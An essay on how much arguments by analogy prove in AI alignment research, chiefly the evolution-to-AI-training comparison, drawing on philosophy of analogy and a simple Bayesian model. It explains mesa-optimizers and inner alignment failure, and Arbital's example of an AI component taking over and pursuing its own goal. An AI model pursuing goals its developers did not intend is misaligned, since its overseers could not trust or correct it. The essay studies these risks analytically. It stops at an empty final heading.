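# Arguing by analogy in AI alignment research, and how much a vague analogy proves

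## What an argument by analogy claims

An argument by analogy concludes that two systems known to be alike in some ways are also alike in another. Doctors argue this way when they expect a drug that helped one patient to help the next, and judges do so when they extend a precedent to a new case. Such arguments are also common in AI alignment, research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss much of their work, describes careful argument by analogy as a powerful tool that breaks down past certain limits.

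The most important comparison in alignment is with human evolution. Suppose someone says that training advanced AI will go as human evolution did: natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but humans ended up wanting other things, so AI systems will end up wanting things their developers did not intend. A listener with no firm view cannot judge how much this should change their mind without knowing what the speaker is claiming, and the comparison alone leaves much of that unspecified.

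The standard form of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out in much the same way as textbooks of critical thinking, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. So T probably has Q as well, or something similar to Q.

S is the source, the familiar system, and T is the target, the less familiar system that the conclusion is about. In the evolution comparison, the source is natural selection and the humans it produced, and the target is AI training and the systems it will produce. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the argument's strength depends on how much the premises support the conclusion.

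A stock example is more than two centuries old. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Preliminary* (modernised text, 2006), argued that the other planets may have inhabitants. They go round the sun as Earth does and take their light from it, some of them turn on an axis, some have moons, and all obey the same law of gravitation. From this he concluded that it is not unreasonable to suppose living creatures on them too. With Mars standing in for the planets, the argument fits into two columns:

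| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| takes its light from the sun | takes its light from the sun |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| has a moon | has moons |
| obeys the law of gravitation | obeys the law of gravitation |
| nearer the sun | farther from the sun |
| supports life | *may support life (inferred)* |

(The moons are an anachronism. Astronomers found those of Mars only in 1877, and Reid claimed moons for some of the planets without naming Mars.)

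The economist John Maynard Keynes named the two kinds of row above the last one. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, here the first five rows. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, here the distance from the sun, which Reid himself mentioned. "Negative" doesn't mean that the analogy is bad. Many other features of Earth belong to neither list, because nobody in Reid's day could tell whether Mars had them. Keynes called these the neutral analogy, and the argument's conclusion always comes from them.

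In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in such a table. Horizontal relations run across a row, from source to target, such as Earth and Mars both turning on an axis. Vertical relations, which are usually causal, run down a column within one system and link the shared features to the feature the argument infers. Reid's table has five horizontal relations but no vertical ones. He never says which similarities made Earth habitable, or how. If turning on an axis helps life by spreading warmth over the whole surface, then the third row is evidence about Mars, but the fourth row adds no evidence if moons do nothing for life, however exact the match.

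Hesse's simplest example shows a vertical relation. As Bartha (2015) presents it in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, someone wonders whether humans live on the moon and notes that Earth and the moon are both spherical, but only Earth has an atmosphere. Although there is one similarity and one difference, the difference decides the question, because humans need air but don't need a spherical planet.

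### A raised probability, or a reason to look

People who argue by analogy may be drawing either of two conclusions, and they often do not say which. One is that the inferred feature is now more probable than it was. In symbols, P(T has Q | the resemblance) > P(T has Q). John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and Reid claimed "some probability" for his conclusion that other planets are inhabited. The inequality by itself is a weak claim, because a rise from 1% to 2% satisfies it as well as a rise from 1% to 60% does. Someone who says only that evolution "makes it more likely" that AI systems will have stray goals has not said how large the increase is.

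Keynes (1921) held in *A Treatise on Probability* that a few shared features make a further one more probable only if we assume that an object's features do not fall into infinitely many groups, each able to exist without the others. If the number of groups is limited, two things that share some features may well share a group, and with it the other features in that group. Keynes added that such an argument yields a definite number only where one can make definite assumptions about how many independent and equally probable influences are at work. Elsewhere, people can call one argument stronger than another without being able to say by how much. Nobody has a list of the independent influences on a trained AI system's goals, so anyone who derives a percentage from the comparison with evolution has added further assumptions.

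The other conclusion is prima facie plausibility, which means that the claim has enough support to merit investigation, without the argument assigning it a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the chemist Joseph Priestley, who in 1769 considered the fact that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and it follows mathematically that a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force inside itself. (Most vertical relations are causal rather than mathematical.) Priestley suggested that electrical force might follow the same law. Many other laws were compatible with what physicists then knew, but the analogy gave them a reason to test this one.

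Philosophers have not found a reliable way to translate between the conclusion that a hypothesis is worth investigating and the conclusion that it is probable to some degree. A person who thinks in probabilities may assign a hypothesis a modest probability because it seems worth investigating, but that number follows from the judgement of plausibility and cannot support it. Charles Darwin closely linked the two conclusions in a letter of 1860. He wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, along with what he knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable in "some very slight degree", and that this entitled him to test whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. On this account, the rest of the support for the hypothesis had to come from those facts, though some historians dispute that Darwin described his reasoning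 correctly.

Readers of Reid have split over his argument, perhaps partly for this reason. The logician Susan Stebbing found it suggestive and "not unplausible", given its modest conclusion, while Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the other planets. Their verdicts are compatible if Stebbing was judging whether the idea deserved attention and Mill was judging whether to believe it. Similarly, when people discuss the evolution comparison, one person can grant that unintended goals in AI systems are worth studying, another can take this as agreement that such goals are likely, and the two then argue about different claims.

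### Vague and precise versions of one comparison

An analogy is vague when the person offering it doesn't say which shared features produce the inferred one. In the table's terms, it has horizontal relations but no vertical relation. Reid's argument is vague in this sense, though he knew the remedy. He wrote that analogy can give considerable probability when the things compared are very similar in nature and there is reason to think them subject to the same laws.

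Here is a vague form of the evolution comparison: "Training an AI is like evolution. Evolution produced creatures that do not care about its aim, so training will produce AIs that do not care about ours."

Here is a more precise version of the argument: "Natural selection and AI training both respond only to results. When two goals lead to equally good results, neither process can favour one over the other, so the resulting creature or system may have either goal. The difference will show when circumstances change."

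The precise version may still be false, but it specifies a shared feature (both processes respond only to results) and a vertical relation (equal results leave the goal undetermined), and an opponent can attack either. Suppose an opponent objects that evolution took millions of years and training takes months. Nobody can tell whether this matters to the vague version, because the speaker never said what the conclusion rests on. The objection counts against the precise version only if the length of the process affects how often two goals lead to equal results, which one could investigate.

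Bartha makes a related distinction between analogy in the narrow sense, which is an explicit and precise list of similarities, and metaphor, which is an evocative, open-ended, high-level comparison such as "heat is a fluid". By this standard, a vague analogy is close to a metaphor. Metaphors have usefully shaped how scientists picture a phenomenon and what they look for next, but they give no basis for judging how confident to be in a conclusion.

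### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and daemons

Most of the terms for the target side of the evolution comparison come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one, because they looked through possible designs for one that would hold water.

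A **base optimizer** is the process that selects or adjusts a system to score well. In AI training it is usually gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network's numerical settings in the direction that improves the score. If engineers train a network to solve mazes, gradient descent is the base optimizer and the score for solving mazes is the base objective.

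A **mesa-optimizer** is a system, produced by a base optimizer, that itself searches for ways to reach a goal (*mesa* means "below" here, as the opposite of *meta*, "above"). A maze network that predicts where several routes would lead and takes the most promising one is a mesa-optimizer, but a network that only follows a learned rule of thumb, such as "turn left at every junction", is not, even if it makes the same moves. The term refers to the whole network and doesn't imply that there is a second agent inside it.

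**Daemon** is an older word for much the same thing. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* ("probably" from 2016, according to the LessWrong Wiki page of the same name) uses it for an optimizer that forms when another process puts a system under heavy pressure to perform. In its example, an advanced AI works hard to improve one of its components, until the component takes over the AI and starts maximizing something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. LessWrong traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted to the SL4 mailing list in December 2003.

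**Inner alignment** is agreement between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective rewarded in training. Suppose every door in the training mazes happens to be red, and the network earns a reward for reaching a door. It would then earn the same reward throughout training whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. If it is later put in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and it competently heads for the red objects, inner alignment has failed. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from outer alignment, which concerns whether the rewarded objective was what the programmers wanted.

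Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" because the older term had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. A word taken from the source of an analogy can suggest the conclusion. A reader who hears that training may produce "daemons" already half expects something with a will of its own. Even the neutral word "optimizer" is a slight stretch for both sides of the analogy. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects writings by the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes natural selection and human intelligence as optimization processes, but only approximately, since neither has a consistent set of preferences.

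### Why alignment research turned to analogies

The systems that worried alignment researchers did not yet exist. Arbital said that all AI systems of its day seemed too weak to produce daemons. About three years later, Hubinger and colleagues still expected mesa-optimizers mainly in machine learning systems more advanced than those of 2019. Researchers who tried to produce a mesa-optimizer on purpose would probably have needed an artificial setup. They would then have had trouble recognising the mesa-optimizer, because they could see little of what goes on inside a neural network and had no general and precise definition of an optimizer.

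According to the *Evolution* page on Issa Rice's wiki, writers on AI risk turn to the evolution of humans and their relatives in particular because it is the only example anyone has of fully general intelligence at the human level. Hubinger and colleagues also used evolution, with natural selection as the base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers, but they added in a footnote that they did not expect the analogy to stand up to intense scrutiny. They offered it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, which is a weaker claim than a forecast by analogy. If human brains do count as optimizers with goals of their own, then a base optimizer has produced a misaligned mesa-optimizer at least once, whatever AI training turns out to be like. But a single case is very little evidence of how often this happens.

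Bartha names two circumstances in which scientists rely on analogies because the usual evidence is scanty: when they want to show that a new hypothesis is plausible, and when, as in archaeology, they have no direct means of testing. For instance, archaeologists in Peru found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots and interpreted them from the practice of living Peruvian potters, who mark their work so that they can pick it out of a shared kiln. Such analogies can mislead. Reid tells of ancient anatomists who seldom dissected human bodies and instead dissected the four-footed animals they thought most similar, which led to many mistakes. Modern anatomists found those mistakes by examining human bodies, but archaeologists cannot observe the Moche potters. Alignment researchers are in the anatomists' position, since a system that does not exist yet may exist later, and then they can examine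 it.

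## Testing whether a similarity bears on the conclusion

Researchers can test a good part of an argument by analogy before they can examine the target, because the argument also depends on claims about the source. They first state the inferred feature precisely enough that someone could later find that the target lacks it. Next, they identify what produces the feature in the source and find out whether the same cause is present in the target. Finally, they look for a difference that would stop the cause from having its usual effect in the target.

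In Hesse's example, the argument that there are people on the moon fails at the third step because the moon has no air, and finding more similarities to Earth would not fix it. Most analogies are harder to test because nobody is sure what produces the feature in the source.

### Why counting similarities fails

It would be convenient to skip these steps and count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates a counting rule in order to reject it. Under this rule, if source and target share at least one known feature, we may infer the further feature with some positive degree of support, unless we have a reason not to. The support rises with the number of known similarities and falls with the number of known differences. (Mill and the economist Roy Harrod tried to justify something close to this by treating the known features as a sample of all the features.)

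The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample that compares the relation "has the same colour as" between swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) between line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches another, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Congruence has the same three properties, so the two relations have three exact similarities. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so the counting rule gives us some reason to expect congruent line segments to gather in groups too, which is absurd. Swans gather because they are social animals, which has nothing to do with the logic of "same colour as".

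A better measure of similarity would not solve the problem with counting similarities, as an example from Davies and Russell (1987), *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, shows. Someone examines a red robin and notices that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. The next red robin will probably also have legs longer than its beak, but there is no reason to expect the scratch. The two birds are equally similar whether we ask about legs or scratches, so a score that measures only how alike they are must give both inferences the same support. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, points out that this holds however well the score is constructed. He adds that two children may resemble each other in many ways without giving us any reason to think that both are named Skippy, although we could use some of the same resemblances to infer a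 shirt size.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a more refined measure, which favours analogies that match whole systems of relations, such as one cause leading to another, over those that match isolated features. But this measure can also rank analogies wrongly. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica more completely than ancient Mars does. By Gentner's measure, the analogy should therefore support life on Mars today more strongly than life on ancient Mars. But cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive despite it. A similarity can thus count against the conclusion if the shared feature is an obstacle.

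Textbooks offer guidelines in place of a formula. According to the eight that the encyclopedia collects, an analogy is stronger when:

- the source and target have more similarities;
- they have fewer differences;
- we know more about both of them;
- the conclusion is more modest;
- the analogy involves causal relations;
- the similarities are structural rather than superficial;
- the similarities are relevant to the conclusion and the differences are not;
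- several analogies support the same conclusion.

These guidelines are sensible, but they can conflict. In the disagreement over Reid's argument, Stebbing could cite the guideline about modest conclusions and Mill the one about knowing enough, and the list doesn't rank them. The guideline about relevance can also override the others, as it does in the swan example, where all three similarities are irrelevant. But it includes no method for finding out which similarities are relevant.

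### What connects the shared features to the inferred one

Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable analogy in science. Some of the similarities must be observable. The properties of the source must be causally related to one another, with no strong reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation holds in the target. Finally, the analogy is unacceptable if anyone has shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties and causal relations.

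Under the last two conditions, an analogy can fail completely despite many similarities, as it should in the swan example. Hesse also used these conditions to explain why physicists gave up an analogy they had found useful. They had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, whose total quantity stays the same. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that work turns into heat and heat into work, so the total quantity of heat can change. Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable because a constant quantity was central to the theory of fluids.

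But all three conditions are too strict. Requiring observable similarities excludes analogies that rest on shared mathematics, including Priestley's successful comparison of electrical force with gravity. The causal condition excludes every analogy within mathematics, because mathematics doesn't involve causes. And whether a difference is essential depends on what one is trying to infer. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the greatest area. One might guess by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the greatest volume. The guess is correct, even though a third dimension seems like an essential difference. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton also objects that philosophers do not agree on what causation is. Hesse herself listed four accounts of it, which may not agree on every case.

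Bartha's articulation model, from a 2010 book, keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but allows them to be predictive, explanatory, functional or merely statistical. An analogy must meet two conditions. The first, prior association, requires the person offering the analogy to state clearly how the shared features are connected with the inferred feature in the source. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that removes something the connection depends on.

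With rectangles and boxes, a proof connects the similarity to the conclusion. Suppose a rectangle has sides x and y. Fixing its perimeter fixes the sum x + y, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the greatest product when they are equal, so the area xy is greatest when x = y. This proof depends on some quantities having a fixed sum and on the goal being to maximize their product.

A box with sides x, y and z has a surface area of 2(xy + yz + zx), so fixing the surface area fixes the sum of xy, yz and zx. Their product is (xyz)², the square of the volume, so the volume is greatest when this product is greatest. The proof depends on a fixed sum and a product to maximize, and both have counterparts in three dimensions. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the greatest product when they are equal, so the volume is greatest when xy = yz = zx, and therefore x = y = z. The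 third dimension is a large difference, but it does not affect anything the proof needs.

*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) presents the test as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate of the analogy and a polite, moderately sceptical critic. How explicit the advocate must be depends on the setting. This is realistic, but it makes the standard easy to meet when the target is obscure, because a critic who knows little about the target will not know of any differences that matter. Critics of comparisons between evolution and future AI systems are often in that position. Bartha limits this problem by claiming only that the conclusions of analogies that pass are prima facie plausible.

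### When one case settles another

Davies and Russell set a much higher standard, which is that we must already know that the shared features determine the one we are inferring. Suppose that John and Bob both own 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchbacks in good condition. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's car is red, we learn nothing about the colour of Bob's. The similarities are the same in both cases, but we already knew that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value but not its colour.

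Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. If F stands for the list of factors and G for the value, the rule is:

if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

Someone can know the rule without knowing what any car is worth. Davies illustrates the simplest version, a yes-or-no question, with the Golden Gate Bridge. Either all cars leaving San Francisco across the bridge have to pay a toll, or none do. A visitor who knows this and sees one car pay can conclude that the others must pay too.

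Our background knowledge must justify the conclusion without making the source redundant. These two requirements are hard to satisfy together, but the determination rule meets both. If Bob already knew that every Mustang of this kind was worth $3,500, he would not need the price of John's car. The determination rule lets him deduce the value of his own car, but only once he knows John's price.

Few rules about complicated systems are this reliable. Davies gives the example of a traveller who thinks nationality determines native language until meeting people from Switzerland, India and Canada. For such cases he proposes a statistical substitute called uniformity, roughly the probability that two things matching in one respect also match in another.

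Suppose the traveller then sees a single green bird of an unfamiliar species and wonders whether the next bird of that species will be green. Davies imagines that the traveller knows ten other species. Nine have fairly uniform colouring, while the tenth varies a great deal and is very common. Suppose, for illustration, that two birds of the same species match in colour 95% of the time in each of the nine species, and 20% of the time in the tenth. The average over species is (9 × 0.95 + 0.20) / 10, or 87.5%. If nine in ten of the pairs the traveller has seen belonged to the variable species, pooling all the pairs would give only 27.5%. The average over species is the better guide because the question is about a new species. The traveller expects green because of the one bird, but the confidence that colour carries over from one bird to the next comes from the other species.

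A matching factor may also be irrelevant. Under the definition of determination, the colour of a man's shirt "determines" how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because the number of steps never changes. Davies therefore defines relevance separately. A factor is relevant if it belongs to some set of factors that determines the outcome, and the set no longer determines the outcome without it. Irrelevant matches neither weaken nor strengthen the inference about the Mustangs.

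According to the encyclopedia, establishing a suitable determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy. Medical researchers, for example, test drugs on animals because they do not know every factor that affects how a drug works.

### Whether only local facts can license an analogy

Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for general criteria. In his view, a good analogical inference rests on a particular fact that covers both source and target, which he calls the fact of analogy. People have to discover such facts by investigating each case.

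His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the lit region. On Earth, sunlight reaches mountain peaks while the plains below are still dark, so he concluded that the points were peaks. He then calculated their heights. The ray that lights a peak grazes the moon's surface at the edge of the sunlit region and continues in a straight line, so the edge, the peak and the moon's centre form a right-angled triangle. He found that the tallest mountain was about four miles high.

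The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows on both the Earth and the Moon. Once Galileo accepted that, the Earth was only a convenient illustration. Norton remarks that Galileo could equally have mentioned someone turning their face towards a lantern, whose nose catches the light first. The risk was in accepting that the dark patches were shadows, since something else might in principle have produced the same pattern.

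Norton also shows that a plausible causal link does not guarantee a true conclusion. Sound waves are motions of air, and water waves are motions of water. When nineteenth-century physicists found that light behaves like a wave, they inferred that it too must be a motion of some medium, which they called the ether. A physicist of the time could have applied all four steps of the test to this argument without finding a fault. Physicists abandoned the ether only after Einstein introduced relativity theory. The test can therefore show only whether an argument is reasonable given what people know.

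Bartha agrees that there is no universal formula, but he objects that researchers often discover the fact of analogy at the end of their work and so cannot use it at the beginning. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the spectral lines of hydrogen, the separate frequencies of light it gives off, with the frequencies of a tuning fork or a vibrating string. They looked for whole-number ratios between the light frequencies, like those in sound. Their only reason to think that atoms vibrate like tuning forks was the analogy itself, and the approach eventually failed. Their inference was never warranted by Norton's standard, yet it seems they were right to look for the ratios.

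I would settle the disagreement by asking what the analogy is supposed to support.

An analogy is enough to make a hypothesis worth testing if the two cases might share a mechanism and nothing known rules that out. Being confident in the hypothesis also requires evidence that they do share it.

### A lightning rod, a painkiller and a water model

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. For example, both give light of the same colour, move swiftly and crookedly, pass through metals, make a cracking noise, kill animals, melt metals, start fires and smell of sulphur. Pointed objects attract the electrical fluid, so Franklin asked whether they also attract lightning.

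The inferred feature is precise, but the argument has a problem at the second step, because Franklin knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points. He knew only that they occurred together in the laboratory. The best case for his inference is that so many agreements suggest that lightning and the electrical fluid are the same thing, in which case lightning should have the fluid's other properties too. Some of the agreements are better evidence for this than others. Passing through metals, for example, is much rarer than moving swiftly. Franklin also said that the two agreed in every respect in which anyone could yet compare them, so he had no known difference to explain. His conclusion, "Let the experiment be made," was suitable for an analogy that is weak on mechanism.

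The discovery of the painkiller meperidine began with a stronger analogy. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing whether some synthetic compounds relieved spasms. The compounds were chemically similar to morphine, and one of them made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that the compound might also have morphine's narcotic effects.

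Schaumann had two similarities where Franklin had twelve, but his bore more directly on the conclusion. A drug's chemical structure affects what it does in the body, so similar structures may cause similar effects. The curved tail was a sign that the compound was acting on mice as morphine does. But any of the chemical differences between the two drugs might have removed the pain relief or added a danger, so the analogy justified further tests but not giving the drug to patients. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

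Engineers have a much stronger analogy when they use flowing water to predict the stresses in a structure under torsion (twisting). The equations for an ideal fluid have the same form as those for torsion. An engineer can therefore build a system of pipes, measure a quantity in the water and calculate the corresponding stress in the planned structure.

Electric current gives a simpler example. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, Δv = iR. The pressure difference along a pipe, for an ideal fluid, equals the flow rate times a constant, Δp = V̇k. If the two constants are numerically equal, the pressure difference at a flow of three units gives the voltage difference at a current of three units. The shared equation is the vertical relation, and engineers have evidence for it in both the source and the target. The fourth step is still needed because real water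 and real materials depart from the ideal. Where they stay close to it, the conclusion follows by calculation.

Even so, the analogy is strong only for the quantities in the equations. Water spills out of a cut pipe, but current does not spill out of a cut wire.

### Yudkowsky's case against surface analogies

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky (2008) attacked the idea that a neural network would be intelligent because it is highly parallel and interconnected, like the human brain. He compared this to the magical "Law of Similarity", as when people pour water on the ground to bring rain. He wrote that the artificial "neurons" were nothing like biological ones, and that earthworms have neurons too. More importantly, building something that resembles the brain in one respect gives no assurance that it will do so in others.

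He contrasted this with a computer chip that does addition. The chip works because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. It would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. If the chip gives the wrong sum, the designer can look for the faulty step. Someone whose brain-like network turns out not to be intelligent can't do this, because they never had an account of how it was supposed to work.

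The demand for a mechanism is sound, but Yudkowsky's example sets the standard so high that meeting it makes analogy unnecessary. A designer who can prove that a chip adds doesn't need the abacus, just as Bob wouldn't need John's car if he already knew the price of every Mustang. Analogies are useful when people know something about what determines an outcome but cannot work out the outcome directly. One commenter made the related point that things are often similar because they have similar causes, so a resemblance is some evidence of similar causes until there are signs of different ones. The charitable reading of Franklin's list is that it offered this kind of evidence.

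The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, objected to dividing features into "surface" and "deep". Comparing a hammer and a mask by texture and colour is superficial if you want to know how hard each is to carry, but those are the right features to compare if you want to hang one on a wall. He is right that relevance depends on the question, but proponents of the argument from brains to neural networks still had to explain why being parallel and interconnected matters for intelligence.

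A later reader quoted Yudkowsky's passage about neural networks and commented, "This has aged poorly." Yudkowsky had written that nobody would succeed in designing AI without first being able to explain how it would produce its abilities. This now looks wrong, since neural networks underlie the most capable AI systems and developers trained them without such an explanation. But his objection to the inference still stands, because many networks with the resemblance he criticised did nothing impressive. An analogy that fails the test gives little support to its conclusion, but the failure is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

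A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Failure By Analogy* defended analogies as a way of generating guesses. Birds flap their wings when they fly, so it is reasonable to try flapping wings on a flying machine, as long as the inventor does not assume they will work. Aeroplanes fly with fixed wings, because air moving past a wing provides lift whether or not the wing flaps. An inventor who copied the flapping had therefore misidentified the cause of lift in birds. The guess was still worth making, because trying it could reveal the mistake.

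### A relevance checklist

These questions apply to any analogy, including comparisons between evolution and AI training. An analogy is vague if the person making it gives no answer to the second question.

1. What exactly is the inferred feature, and is the claim that it is probable or only that it merits investigation?
2. What produces the feature in the source, and is the evidence for this a known mechanism, a shared equation or only a correlation?
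3. What evidence is there, apart from the resemblance itself, that the same cause is present in the target?
4. Does any known difference remove or counteract that cause, and do any of the similarities count against the conclusion?
5. Do people know enough about the target that they would probably have noticed such a difference?
6. What does the source add to what people could work out from the target alone?
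7. What observation of the target would show that the inference was wrong?

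## How far one comparison can move a probability when data are scarce

An analogy can satisfy every question on the checklist and still leave a listener unsure how far to change their mind. That depends on the prior and the likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability the listener gave the claim before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

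Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines them most simply in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

To use invented numbers for Schaumann's mice again, suppose he expected one in twenty of his compounds to relieve pain, and that 60% of compounds that relieve pain make a mouse's tail curve, while only 6% of the others do. A curved tail then has a likelihood ratio of 60/6, or 10. It raises the odds that a compound relieves pain from 1:19 to 10:19, and the probability from 5% to about 34%. A ratio of 1 would have left the probability at 5%, and a ratio below 1 would have lowered it.

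Schaumann could have measured this ratio by testing a few hundred compounds. Nobody can measure it for the comparison between human evolution and AI training, because human evolution happened once and the AI systems people most want to know about don't exist yet. The ratio there has to come from a model of how the two cases are connected.

### A model with one unknown

The following illustrative model is much simpler than any real case. The source and the target each either have a feature Q or lack it, and each has Q with prior probability p. With probability r, the relevance probability, one mechanism fixes the outcome in both, so both have Q or both lack it. Otherwise the two outcomes are independent.

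Someone now learns that the source has Q. If the mechanism is shared, the target has Q as well. If it isn't, the source is uninformative and the target still has Q with probability p. So:

P(target has Q | source has Q) = r + (1 − r)p.

The likelihood ratio follows from asking how probable it was that the source would have Q. If the target has Q, that probability is r + (1 − r)p. If the target lacks Q, the source can have it only when the mechanism is not shared, which gives (1 − r)p. The ratio is therefore:

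[r + (1 − r)p] / [(1 − r)p].

With a prior of 0.3, the same observation of the same source raises the target's probability by an amount that depends on r. If r = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the likelihood ratio is 0.37/0.27, or about 1.4. If r = 0.6, the probability rises to 0.72, and the ratio is 6.

| r | Target, if p = 0.3 | Likelihood ratio | Target, if p = 0.01 | Likelihood ratio |
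|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 6 | 0.60 | 151 |

In the right-hand columns, even a modest-sounding r of 0.1 raises a 1% claim to almost 11%, because the final probability can never be lower than r. Anyone who grants a one-in-ten chance that AI training shares the relevant mechanism with evolution has granted at least a 10% chance of the conclusion, however far-fetched it seemed before. Anyone who finds that too high has reason to reconsider the one-in-ten estimate. An analogy adds almost nothing to a claim that was already likely. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, for example, the result is 0.91.

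Most people would consider more than one value of r plausible. With one source, they can use the average, weighted by how likely they think each value is, because the formula is linear in r. Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 can use 0.3, which raises a prior of 0.3 to 0.51.

The model also covers only analogies where a shared mechanism would make the two outcomes agree. It cannot represent similarities that count against the conclusion, such as the cold that Antarctica shares with present-day Mars.

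### A second source, and the first one retold

Textbooks say that several analogies for one conclusion are stronger than one. We can see when this is true by adding a second source. Now r is the chance that all three cases share the mechanism, and if they don't, their outcomes are independent. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.1 as before, the first source has already raised the target's probability to 0.37.

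Suppose an independent second source also has Q. The two sources were bound to agree if the mechanism is shared, and less likely to agree otherwise, so their agreement is evidence of a shared mechanism. Its probability goes up from 0.1 to 0.1/0.37, or 0.27. The target's probability becomes 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.3, which is 0.49. In general it is:

[r + (1 − r)p²] / [r + (1 − r)p].

A third agreeing source would take it to 0.69 and a fourth to 0.86.

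The first source could not raise r in this way, because it had a 30% chance of showing Q whether or not the mechanism was shared. Seeing Q there was therefore no evidence about whether the source was relevant, so a single case leaves r unchanged, however striking it is.

If the second source only retells the first, the probability stays at 0.37. Someone who reads Reid's argument and then finds it again in a logic textbook still has evidence from only one inhabited planet. Real sources often share some of their history, in which case the second should move the probability, but by less than an independent source would.

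If the second source lacks Q, no single mechanism can have determined all three outcomes, and the probability that the target has Q returns to 0.3. That drop is too large for most real cases, because the model assumes that either all three cases share the mechanism or none do, whereas a target might share it with only one source. Even so, someone who has looked only for agreeing cases doesn't know whether the right figure is 0.49 or 0.3.

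### Mill's proportion and Harrod's urn

Mill proposed the most direct way to read r, or the final probability, off a list of similarities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that the second has any further property of the first. His only condition was that people know a good deal about both. He would apply the rule to a newly discovered plant, since botanists know so much about plants in general, but not to Reid's planets, whose unknown properties far outnumbered the known ones.

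In 1956 Harrod gave this idea a mathematical form. He treated the source's properties as balls in an urn, with (say) red balls for the properties the target shares. The known properties are the balls drawn so far. If only half the balls were red, the chance of drawing at least nine red ones in ten would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. So if nine of ten known properties are shared, it is reasonable to think that most of the balls are red and that the next one drawn will be too.

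The arithmetic is correct, but properties, unlike balls, can be divided and counted in different ways. The table for Reid's argument has five similarities and one difference, so Mill's rule gives 5/6, or 0.83. But Mars's greater distance from the sun also means a longer year, weaker sunlight and a colder surface. Listing those three differences instead of the distance lowers the result to 5/8, or 0.63, without any new evidence about Mars.

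The draws aren't random either. A person drawing from an urn can't choose what comes out, but an advocate of an analogy lists similarities and a critic lists differences. According to the encyclopedia, later versions of the sampling argument have not solved these two problems. It is hard to see how they could without an independent way to decide which properties matter.

Hesse noticed a different limit in Keynes's attempt to justify analogy. Under Keynes's assumptions, known similarities raise the probability of the conclusion if there are no known differences, but leave it unchanged if there is a real difference. Every comparison with AI training has known differences, so the similarities don't raise the probability even for a reader who accepts all of Keynes's assumptions.

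### Why r is hardest to know where analogies are most wanted

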